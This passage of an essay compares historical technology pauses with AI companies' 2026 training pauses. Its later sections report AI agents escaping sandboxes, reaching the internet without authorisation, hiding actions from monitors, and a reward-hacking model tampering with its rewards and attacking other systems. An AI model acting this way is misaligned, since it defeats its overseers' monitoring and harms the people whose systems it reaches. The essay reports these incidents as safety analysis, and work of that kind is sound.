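The NIH relaxed its rules as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents failed to happen, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). So there was probably no disaster for the moratorium to prevent, but nobody knew that in 1974. The moratorium gave scientists time to investigate the danger, and the rules let them continue their research while they did. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with calming public fears, though not at once. On the day the NIH published its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning all such research, including at Harvard and MIT.

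The moratorium did not weaken the commercial race. In November 1974, while it was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques, naming as inventors Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH rules came out. Cohen later argued that the patent would make the work safer, since Stanford could license it only to companies that agreed to follow the NIH rules. Yi finds little evidence that the patent had this effect. In the race to clone the gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules.

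James Watson, who had supported the moratorium, came to regret it and campaigned against any law on the subject. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* discusses a documentary history he co-edited in 1981, which describes events that began with calls for a moratorium and ended almost eight years later in a worldwide boom. Anyone hoping to stop genetic engineering would call that outcome a failure, but Berg wanted only to make it safe, and the delay did him little harm.

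### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The halt to nuclear testing was aimed at both radioactive fallout and the arms race, but it affected them very differently. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, informally and without inspections, while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union ended the halt after a little under three years by resuming tests on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

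The table gives the usual count of tests by all countries.

| Year | Nuclear tests worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 |
| 1958 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 (all French) |
| 1961 | 71 |
| 1962 | 178 |
| 1963 | 50 |

The three powers rushed to test before the halt and again after it. From 1959 to 1962 there were 252 tests, averaging 63 a year, slightly more than in 1957. The Soviet series of 1961 included the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. This surge in testing is the clearest historical example of the rebound that people fear after an AI pause. Weapons laboratories had kept designing during the halt, so they had a backlog of designs to try. Scientists at Los Alamos had even carried out a few dozen experiments with nuclear yields so small that the government didn't count them as tests.

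The treaty came in August 1963, two years after the moratorium had collapsed. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Geneva negotiators had spent years on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides never agreed on how many inspections this would require. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

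Fallout declined after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Radioactive carbon in the air of the northern hemisphere had almost doubled by then, and it has fallen ever since. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. But the arms race continued. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986.

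The moratorium's contribution to the treaty is hard to measure. It gave negotiators time to learn what they could verify, and it showed that the great powers could stop testing for a while. But it caused resentment, since many Americans believed the Soviet Union had used the talks as cover while it prepared to test. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger about fallout probably did more to bring about the treaty.

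### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter viruses to find out what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, influenza researchers voluntarily halted such work for a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at US government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in these ways. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

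The pause lasted just over three years. It affected about twenty projects at first, and the NIH later let around half of them continue. Meanwhile, an advisory board held public meetings and commissioned a risk-benefit analysis of about 1,000 pages. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing individual projects before funding them. Within about a year it had approved new influenza work by both teams whose experiments had started the dispute.

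The government resumed funding because it had a review procedure, not because anyone had found a safer way to do the experiments. The procedure applied only to federally funded work, and it covered so few experiments that only a handful of projects went through it in the first five years. Nobody knows whether dangerous experiments became rarer worldwide, because other countries and private funders could continue and no one was counting. The argument continued, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump, whose first administration had lifted the pause, ordered another one while officials wrote a stricter policy.

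### Ozone-depleting substances since 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

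The original protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. CFCs would still have kept building up in the air. In the late 1980s, factories and old equipment added roughly 6% a year to the amount of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, in the air, and natural processes removed roughly 2%, so the amount grew by about 4% a year. Halving emissions would have slowed that growth to about 1%. The amount would have started to fall only if emissions were cut by more than two thirds. Governments strengthened the protocol in 1990 and again in 1992, and rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for almost all uses by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

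The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and has fallen since. The United Nations' scientific assessment of 2022 found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The recovery is slow because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years.

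Companies could give up CFCs because chemists had found substitutes. The largest producer, DuPont, had resisted limits for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It expected to sell the replacements, and a rule that also applied to its competitors made the switch less risky. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and from the early 1990s a fund paid poorer countries' costs. Governments were soon better off joining than staying out, and eventually every country joined.

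Some producers still violated the ban on CFCs. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Researchers used measurements from stations in East Asia to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within about two years. Scientists detected the violation by sampling the air, without inspecting factories.

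### The attack on Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Unlike the other four measures, this was a delay that one country imposed on another by force. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from getting an atomic bomb. Former prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the attack had delayed the Iraqi programme by as much as fifteen years.

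Whether the attack on Osiraq delayed an Iraqi bomb at all depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates ranging from 1 kg a year (the CIA) through 2 kg (the Iraqis) and 4 kg (the French) to 8 kg (the Israelis). Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed anywhere from seven or eight months to five years to produce enough for one bomb, assuming that nobody interfered.

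Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed if Iraq had tried to make plutonium for a weapon at Osirak. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and international inspectors visited regularly. Producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, and France, the only supplier, could cut that off. Betts (2006) adds in *The Osirak Fallacy* that Iraq had not begun to build the separate plant it would have needed to extract plutonium on any significant scale. On this view, inspectors already had the reactor under control when Israel destroyed it.

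After the attack, Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, brought back an imprisoned physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, to help build a bomb in secret. The nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq hid it from inspectors while staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to look innocent. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

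*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. It found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced it to take a harder and slower route to the bomb. Her claim that Iraq had no weapons programme before the attack is probably compatible with Reiter's report that Saddam had ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes a leader who kept telling his aides that he needed the bomb, and a nuclear programme that lacked direction.

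Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case that the attack worked. He argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was so difficult to produce that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kg of plutonium a year, is far above the others, and that Iraq would have had to solve several bomb design problems with either material. Reiter's argument seems stronger, though his conclusion depends on inspections that Iraq never had the chance to try to evade.

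The former US official Kenneth Pollack defends the attack differently, arguing that it needed only to delay the bomb until something else stopped Saddam. This is a good argument about delay in general. If the attack did cause any delay, it turned out to matter, because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Bombing during that war missed large parts of the secret programme, so inspectors had to find and destroy the rest. But nobody in 1981 could have planned on an Iraqi blunder nine years later. Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Iraq might well have been able to make a nuclear weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait.

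Attacks on nuclear facilities may work better against countries with less advanced programmes. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with almost no nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding costs too much. Syria, for example, does not seem to have replaced the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. She suggests that a country that can already make its own bomb material may instead speed up. The major AI powers are more like the advanced country, because they have many skilled researchers and could rebuild a data centre. This is another reason to doubt that countries could stably hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

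### Where the lasting effects came from

One way to compare these cases is to imagine what would have happened without each halt. Without the attack on Osirak, Iraq might have had a smaller nuclear programme under inspection. Without the testing moratorium, countries would probably still have signed a treaty in the 1960s, since fallout would have frightened people even more. The US government could have commissioned its 1,000-page study of virus research without stopping the research, although officials and virologists might have paid the study less attention.

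The halt mattered more for recombinant DNA research. If Berg and his colleagues had only called a conference, other laboratories would have continued the experiments in the meantime, and some would have had results to defend by the time the conference produced rules. Because scientists stopped first, they could still decide whether and how to proceed. The halt was also short, most of the people affected relied on the same funder, and experts could tell within a few years whether the danger was real.

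The ozone agreement had the largest lasting effect. Governments began by agreeing on a schedule rather than a pause, and industry developed substitutes to meet it. Once companies had changed their factories, they had little reason to go back to CFCs, and most probably wouldn't even if the protocol lapsed. By contrast, the atmospheric test ban removed the fallout but left the military with a reason to test. It has lasted partly because the military found underground testing an acceptable substitute.

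Incentives can also change for the worse. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear weapon more than before and had fewer foreigners watching him. The gene-splicing moratorium didn't cause the rush for patents, but it did nothing to stop it, and researchers who felt most bound by the moratorium risked losing credit and money to those who felt less bound.

The Montreal Protocol easily meets the tests for a decisive measure. It reversed a measured trend, and the effect would probably outlast the agreement. The 1963 treaty meets the tests for fallout but not for the arms race. The moratorium before it fails on persistence because it reduced the number of tests for less than three years. The gene-splicing moratorium left lasting rules and habits, but the trend in genetic engineering hardly changed and the risk was probably small to begin with, so it was a sensible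 precaution but not a decisive one. The same is true of the pause on virus research, whose rules were weaker.

### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

None of these technologies is much like AI. The table roughly rates each one on the features that seem most likely to affect whether restraint lasts.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Could outsiders see violations? | Military value | Commercial value |
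|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories, mostly with public funding | Not easily | Uncertain | High, but only just becoming clear |
| Nuclear tests | Three countries, later five | Yes in the air, often not underground | Very high | Very low |
| Gain-of-function research | A few laboratories | Not easily, until they published | Low | Low |
| CFCs | A few large producers, but users everywhere | Yes, from air samples | Low | High, with good substitutes |
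| Osirak | One country | The reactor yes, the later programme no | Very high | Low |
| Frontier AI | A few companies in a few countries, with many followers | Large data centres yes, algorithms no | High | Very high |

AI is subject to military rivalry, as nuclear weapons were, and has more commercial value than CFCs or early genetic engineering. No halt in the table had to withstand both pressures. Investors weren't pressing governments to resume nuclear tests, and a chemical company that gave up CFCs didn't leave its country vulnerable to a rival.

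The comparison with AI is most useful on the question of what can be detected. In 1963 governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect, and testing moved underground. After 1981 Iraq moved its nuclear work to uninspected sites. An AI agreement that covered only large training runs would probably shift effort similarly, towards smaller runs and better algorithms. The ozone case is more encouraging because scientists could measure the banned gas wherever it came from, but training a dangerous model leaves no such trace in the air.

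The lack of a substitute may be a bigger problem. CFCs were useful for cooling and making foam, and other chemicals could do both. For AI, the closest equivalents would be a training method known to be safe or tools that did most of what people wanted from a superintelligence. Aguirre hopes for such tools, but neither option is as well developed as the replacements for CFCs were when DuPont gave up CFCs. Even with a successful substitute, existing AI systems would remain, whereas CFCs slowly break down.

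The moratorium on gene splicing most resembles the AI case in how it began. The researchers themselves raised the alarm before anything had gone wrong, and they disagreed about whether the danger was real. But they could put the dangerous organism in a sealed room and weaken it until it could hardly survive outside. People don't know how to do the equivalent with a system that might be cleverer than they are. They also may not get several years of harmless experience, or several small accidents, from which to learn how great the danger is.

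### Is restraint rarer than it looks, or more common?

Five cases can't show how often restraint works, and these five are famous partly because something dramatic happened. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who has studied a wider range of cases, thinks technological restraint is more common than people assume. Between 31 and 38 countries at least seriously considered developing nuclear weapons, and most of them abandoned the effort. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Other abandoned projects include nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet.

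Grace gives more examples involving valuable technologies. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Scientists in different countries have barely pursued human cloning, although their governments never had to negotiate about it. Most of these examples, like the slowdown in building nuclear power plants, involve rules or taboos that lasted for decades, and few began as a pause with a set end date. The strep A ban also shows that long restraint can be a serious mistake.

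Maas warns that undeveloped technologies are hard to study. People remember the weapons that countries built, but records of those that countries considered and rejected survive mainly in archives, if at all. People can also easily conclude afterwards that a rejected technology would never have worked, even if those involved thought it would and gave it up for other reasons. He believes both effects make restraint look rarer than it was.

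There is also a bias in the other direction, because some of the projects on Maas's list were useless or too expensive. Suppose that governments considered 40 dangerous technologies, built 20 and dropped 20. If historians know about all 20 that were built but only 5 that were dropped, they will find restraint in 5 cases out of 25, or 20%, when the true figure is 50%. But if 15 of the 20 dropped technologies would never have worked, governments gave up only 5 of the 25 that would have, which is also 20%. The rate among technologies that would have worked matters more for AI, since few people now doubt that AI works. Maas accepts that motives are often hard to separate, and he counts his cases only as candidate examples of restraint.

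Maas is also cautious about applying these precedents to AI. He thinks the technologies that countries gave up on their own often needed long development without profit, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. AI already makes money at every stage and has many developers. He concludes that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint but should not treat history as a plan for achieving it.

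Every comparison with an existential risk is also biased, because historians can only study dangers that people survived. If a moratorium had failed and the technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Such failures were not necessarily likely in the past, but their absence from the record is weak evidence that people would survive the next failure.

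## What have pauses and delays in AI changed so far?

AI developers have a much shorter history of restraint than biologists or the nuclear powers. For about three years people asked for pauses, and companies promised to pause under certain conditions. In 2026 two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their work and said so publicly.

### The 2023 letter and the companies' promises

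The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

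No developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not promise to hold back. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra, which by Epoch AI's estimate took more compute to train than GPT-4. The letter may have made people more willing to talk about a pause, but its effect is hard to isolate because ChatGPT had already drawn so much attention to AI. Since nobody tried a six-month pause, there is no evidence from this episode about whether one would have worked.

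Companies then wrote their own conditions for pausing. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company chose its own threshold and could rewrite its policy.

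In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The old policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A promise that depends on a significant lead may therefore seldom apply.

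OpenAI's promise slowed one model. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its unreleased model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The promise didn't guarantee this, since OpenAI could have rewritten the framework instead, but a threshold chosen in advance probably made it harder to carry on as before. Companies also sometimes pause without having promised to. About nine months after removing its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run.

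### What stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses came after AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests or training, or after evidence that a new model might be unusually good at cyberattacks. The table lists the main pauses. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

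| Developer and date | What stopped or slipped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Repaired environments had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run started under new safety and security requirements |
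| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL | Evaluations and most RL resumed, with new monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
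| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January |

None of these was a general halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued its other research and its work on customer products during the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says both companies were slowing or staging some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

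OpenAI seems to have used the time sensibly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company checked research workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first. It also continued smaller training runs to look for evidence that the largest would be safe. This resembles the pauses for safety research in Gan's model, although those last a year.

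OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company started its largest run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments. It released Astra six days later, 27 days after announcing that it was slowing the model down. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest run to date.

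The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and then resumed training. Deliberately trying to break the safeguards is a much better basis for resuming than a preset date, but OpenAI both ran the test and decided that it had passed.

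GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI held back a model it had already built. The company said in a document published on 18 November that it had postponed the release to have more time to meet its own safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI had planned the release for October, so GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two and a half to seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1 Astra. People outside OpenAI cannot easily tell how much safer the later model is.

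Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the terms on which the company restarted external cyber evaluations. Testers must by default use a hardened sandbox without internet access and confirm beforehand that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for forbidden workarounds. They must also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because a model that believes it has no access may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation.

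### Can outsiders tell that a company has paused?

Anthropic's delay from November to January is the longest of these training pauses and the hardest to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough.

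Anthropic's stock-market prospectus gives some independent reason to believe that the delay is real. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts this but doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic says that holding back its Mythos model from February to June did set it back. Amodei estimates that the company probably lost much of a lead of several months.

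A company could also cite safety to explain a delay it needed for other reasons. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that some people discussing OpenAI's August pause online suspected this. If a training run goes badly, stopping it "for safety" looks better than admitting that it failed, and outsiders would see the same thing either way. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. But to judge what a pause achieved, evaluators would need the run's original schedule, its results so far, and proof that the chips are idle.

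Anthropic didn't stop all work on its next model, either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing and that Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay. If they recovered a third of the lost time, a six-week pause would delay the finished model by four weeks. The actual fraction is unknown, although Amodei says it is well short of the whole.

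### Slowing a rival with export controls

The United States has also tried to slow Chinese AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Like the attack on Osirak, this is a delay that one country imposes on another, though without force. The restrictions limit the compute available to Chinese developers but don't restrict what research they do with it.

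US chip export controls do seem to hurt Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But the controls had gaps. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that the US government restricted only a year later. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on many reasoning tests. The policy has not been steady, either. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the ones it could sell there before.

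In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at only about three months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some open-weight models are American. For late 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and Amodei supports export controls and has a commercial interest in the race.

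These estimates don't show that the gap in months has clearly widened, but the gap in capability may still have grown. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, the frontier has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Being seven months behind meant a gap of about 5 points at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, and means about 9 points at the newer rate of 15.

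A constant gap doesn't show whether the controls worked. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up, or American companies might have stayed ahead anyway through money and experience. To tell which, one would need to know what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited access to chips.

The gap between the United States and China limits how long American companies can slow down together before China catches up. A six-week delay would use up roughly a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. Within the United States, where the leaders may be only three months apart, the same delay could use up half of a lead. Amodei therefore combines pacing at home with export controls on China, which are meant to preserve the time that pacing uses. Zvi thinks Amodei understates the American lead, especially in the ability to advance the frontier rather than follow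 it. If Zvi is right, American companies could safely slow down by more than Amodei proposes, provided they did it together.

### Why a pause of weeks hardly shows

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026. The pauses that summer had no obvious effect on the trend, but they were too short to have one. The table shows how much each length of pause would lower the index if the whole industry stopped at once and nobody made up the lost time.

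| Length of pause | At 14 points a year | At 16 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Six months, as in the 2023 letter | 7 | 8 |

Epoch AI's tables have given the same model scores 0.4 points apart in different editions. An 11-day industry-wide pause would therefore affect scores about as much as a routine revision of the data. A six-month pause would probably have been easy to see, at least for a while.

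No pause has covered the whole industry, and the index follows the best model from any developer. Suppose one developer is about to release a model that scores 160 and a rival is about to release one that scores 159. If the first developer waits six weeks, the best available score is 159 instead of 160 during those weeks, then rises to 160. If the rival's model scored 161, the delay would not change the best available score.

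The effect may also come long after the pause. A training run that starts six weeks late produces a finished model months later, and by then many other things have changed. 刘 reports that Altman expected the August pause to affect more distant releases rather than the next ones, so Astra's appearance in early September is weak evidence of that pause's effect.

OpenAI has published another measure of its models, the logarithm of perplexity, which tracks how badly they predict text they have not seen. Lower scores are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began producing important mathematical results after an upgrade, when its score was about 0.76. OpenAI says that progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026, when it paused three or more times, depending on how one counts,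 which seems at first to show that pausing made no difference.

But the measure mostly reflects pretraining, and the August pause stopped reinforcement learning, so even a much longer pause of that kind might not have changed it. Anthropic is delaying pretraining, so its scores would be more informative, but it would have to publish them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also quotes Microsoft's AI chief as saying that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, so Anthropic's could not simply be set beside OpenAI's.

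The trend is also hard to interpret because of when companies pause. OpenAI paused partly because its internal research was progressing so rapidly. If companies tend to pause when their models are improving fastest, pauses will coincide with unusually rapid progress even if every pause slows it down.

Isolating the effect of a pause would require two similar companies, one of which paused for reasons unrelated to its progress, and no such pair exists. The companies that paused also changed their security, moved staff and bought more chips in the same months, while their rivals were free to respond. Outside evaluators could check internal schedules before and after a pause, which would at least establish how late each model was, but not what everyone else would have done without the pause.

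### What outlasted the pauses

Changes in safeguards are easier to see than any change in capability. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

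This monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. It adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers (running a model rather than updating it). If a training run consisted entirely of monitored inference on a fixed number of chips, a run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve, and the delay would recur on every such run for as long as OpenAI kept the monitoring. The true delay is smaller because real runs also include unmonitored work and OpenAI can buy more chips.

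The August improvements did not prevent the September breach, which came about three weeks after the largest run began. This is fairly strong evidence that two weeks was not long enough to secure OpenAI's research systems, or that the company looked in the wrong places. The second pause revealed further weaknesses, and OpenAI's evaluators found others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

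Anthropic's freeze in April is probably the best evidence that work done during a pause can make models safer. Its engineers had been creating RL environments faster than they could check them. Some environments contained tasks that a model could solve only by cheating, or scoring errors that rewarded cheating. During the month-long freeze, the engineers rebuilt the system and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments then in use. They reinstated the flagged environments only after repairing them.

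Anthropic later tested how much such defects matter by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

This is close to a controlled experiment, which is rare in the debate about pauses, but it probably overstates the benefit of the freeze. The test model trained only on defective environments, whereas without the freeze they would have made up perhaps a tenth of a model's training. Anthropic also admits that reviewers later dismissed some genuine warnings, so some flawed environments stayed in use. Despite the repairs, its models accessed real computer systems without authorisation in the incidents it reported in July. Anthropic later said its checks before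 release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

The pauses only partly explain these changes, since a company whose agents had just attacked somebody would presumably improve its security even if it kept training. But a halt also stops the unsafe work until the repair is ready, and gives the engineers waiting to resume a reason to finish it. Anthropic deliberately used this incentive in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and made each team meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work.

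Outside evaluation has also improved, though less than the companies promised. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to embed evaluators, but Zvi writes that neither company has given them full employee-like access, because both want to protect their intellectual property. That reason is understandable, but without full access the evaluators depend on the company for what they see.

Government rules have changed less. The companies decided on all of these pauses themselves, and OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily when it delayed Astra. In September the administration and several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. As late as the end of November, Lotz wrote that American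 states had led AI regulation while the federal government argued about whether to overrule them.

On the turning test, the 2026 pauses did not lower the level of AI capability, and there is no sign that they slowed its growth. They probably lowered the hazard rate for a few weeks by stopping risky training and evaluations. The better monitoring and training environments may have kept it lower than it would otherwise have been, which would pass the persistence test in a small way. But Exame reports that employees of both companies told Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than their predecessors. The hazard rate could therefore be rising despite better safeguards, and nothing published so far shows that the chance of an existential catastrophe has fallen much.

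Pauses and delays have changed the incentive to race least. OpenAI stopped its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and Anthropic had the same uncertainty when it began its delay in November. Each company gave up time that a rival could use, and each has since asked for rules that would bind other laboratories. By the definition used here, their pauses were preventive measures that left some useful safeguards in place. The next company to pause will face nearly the same disadvantages as they did.
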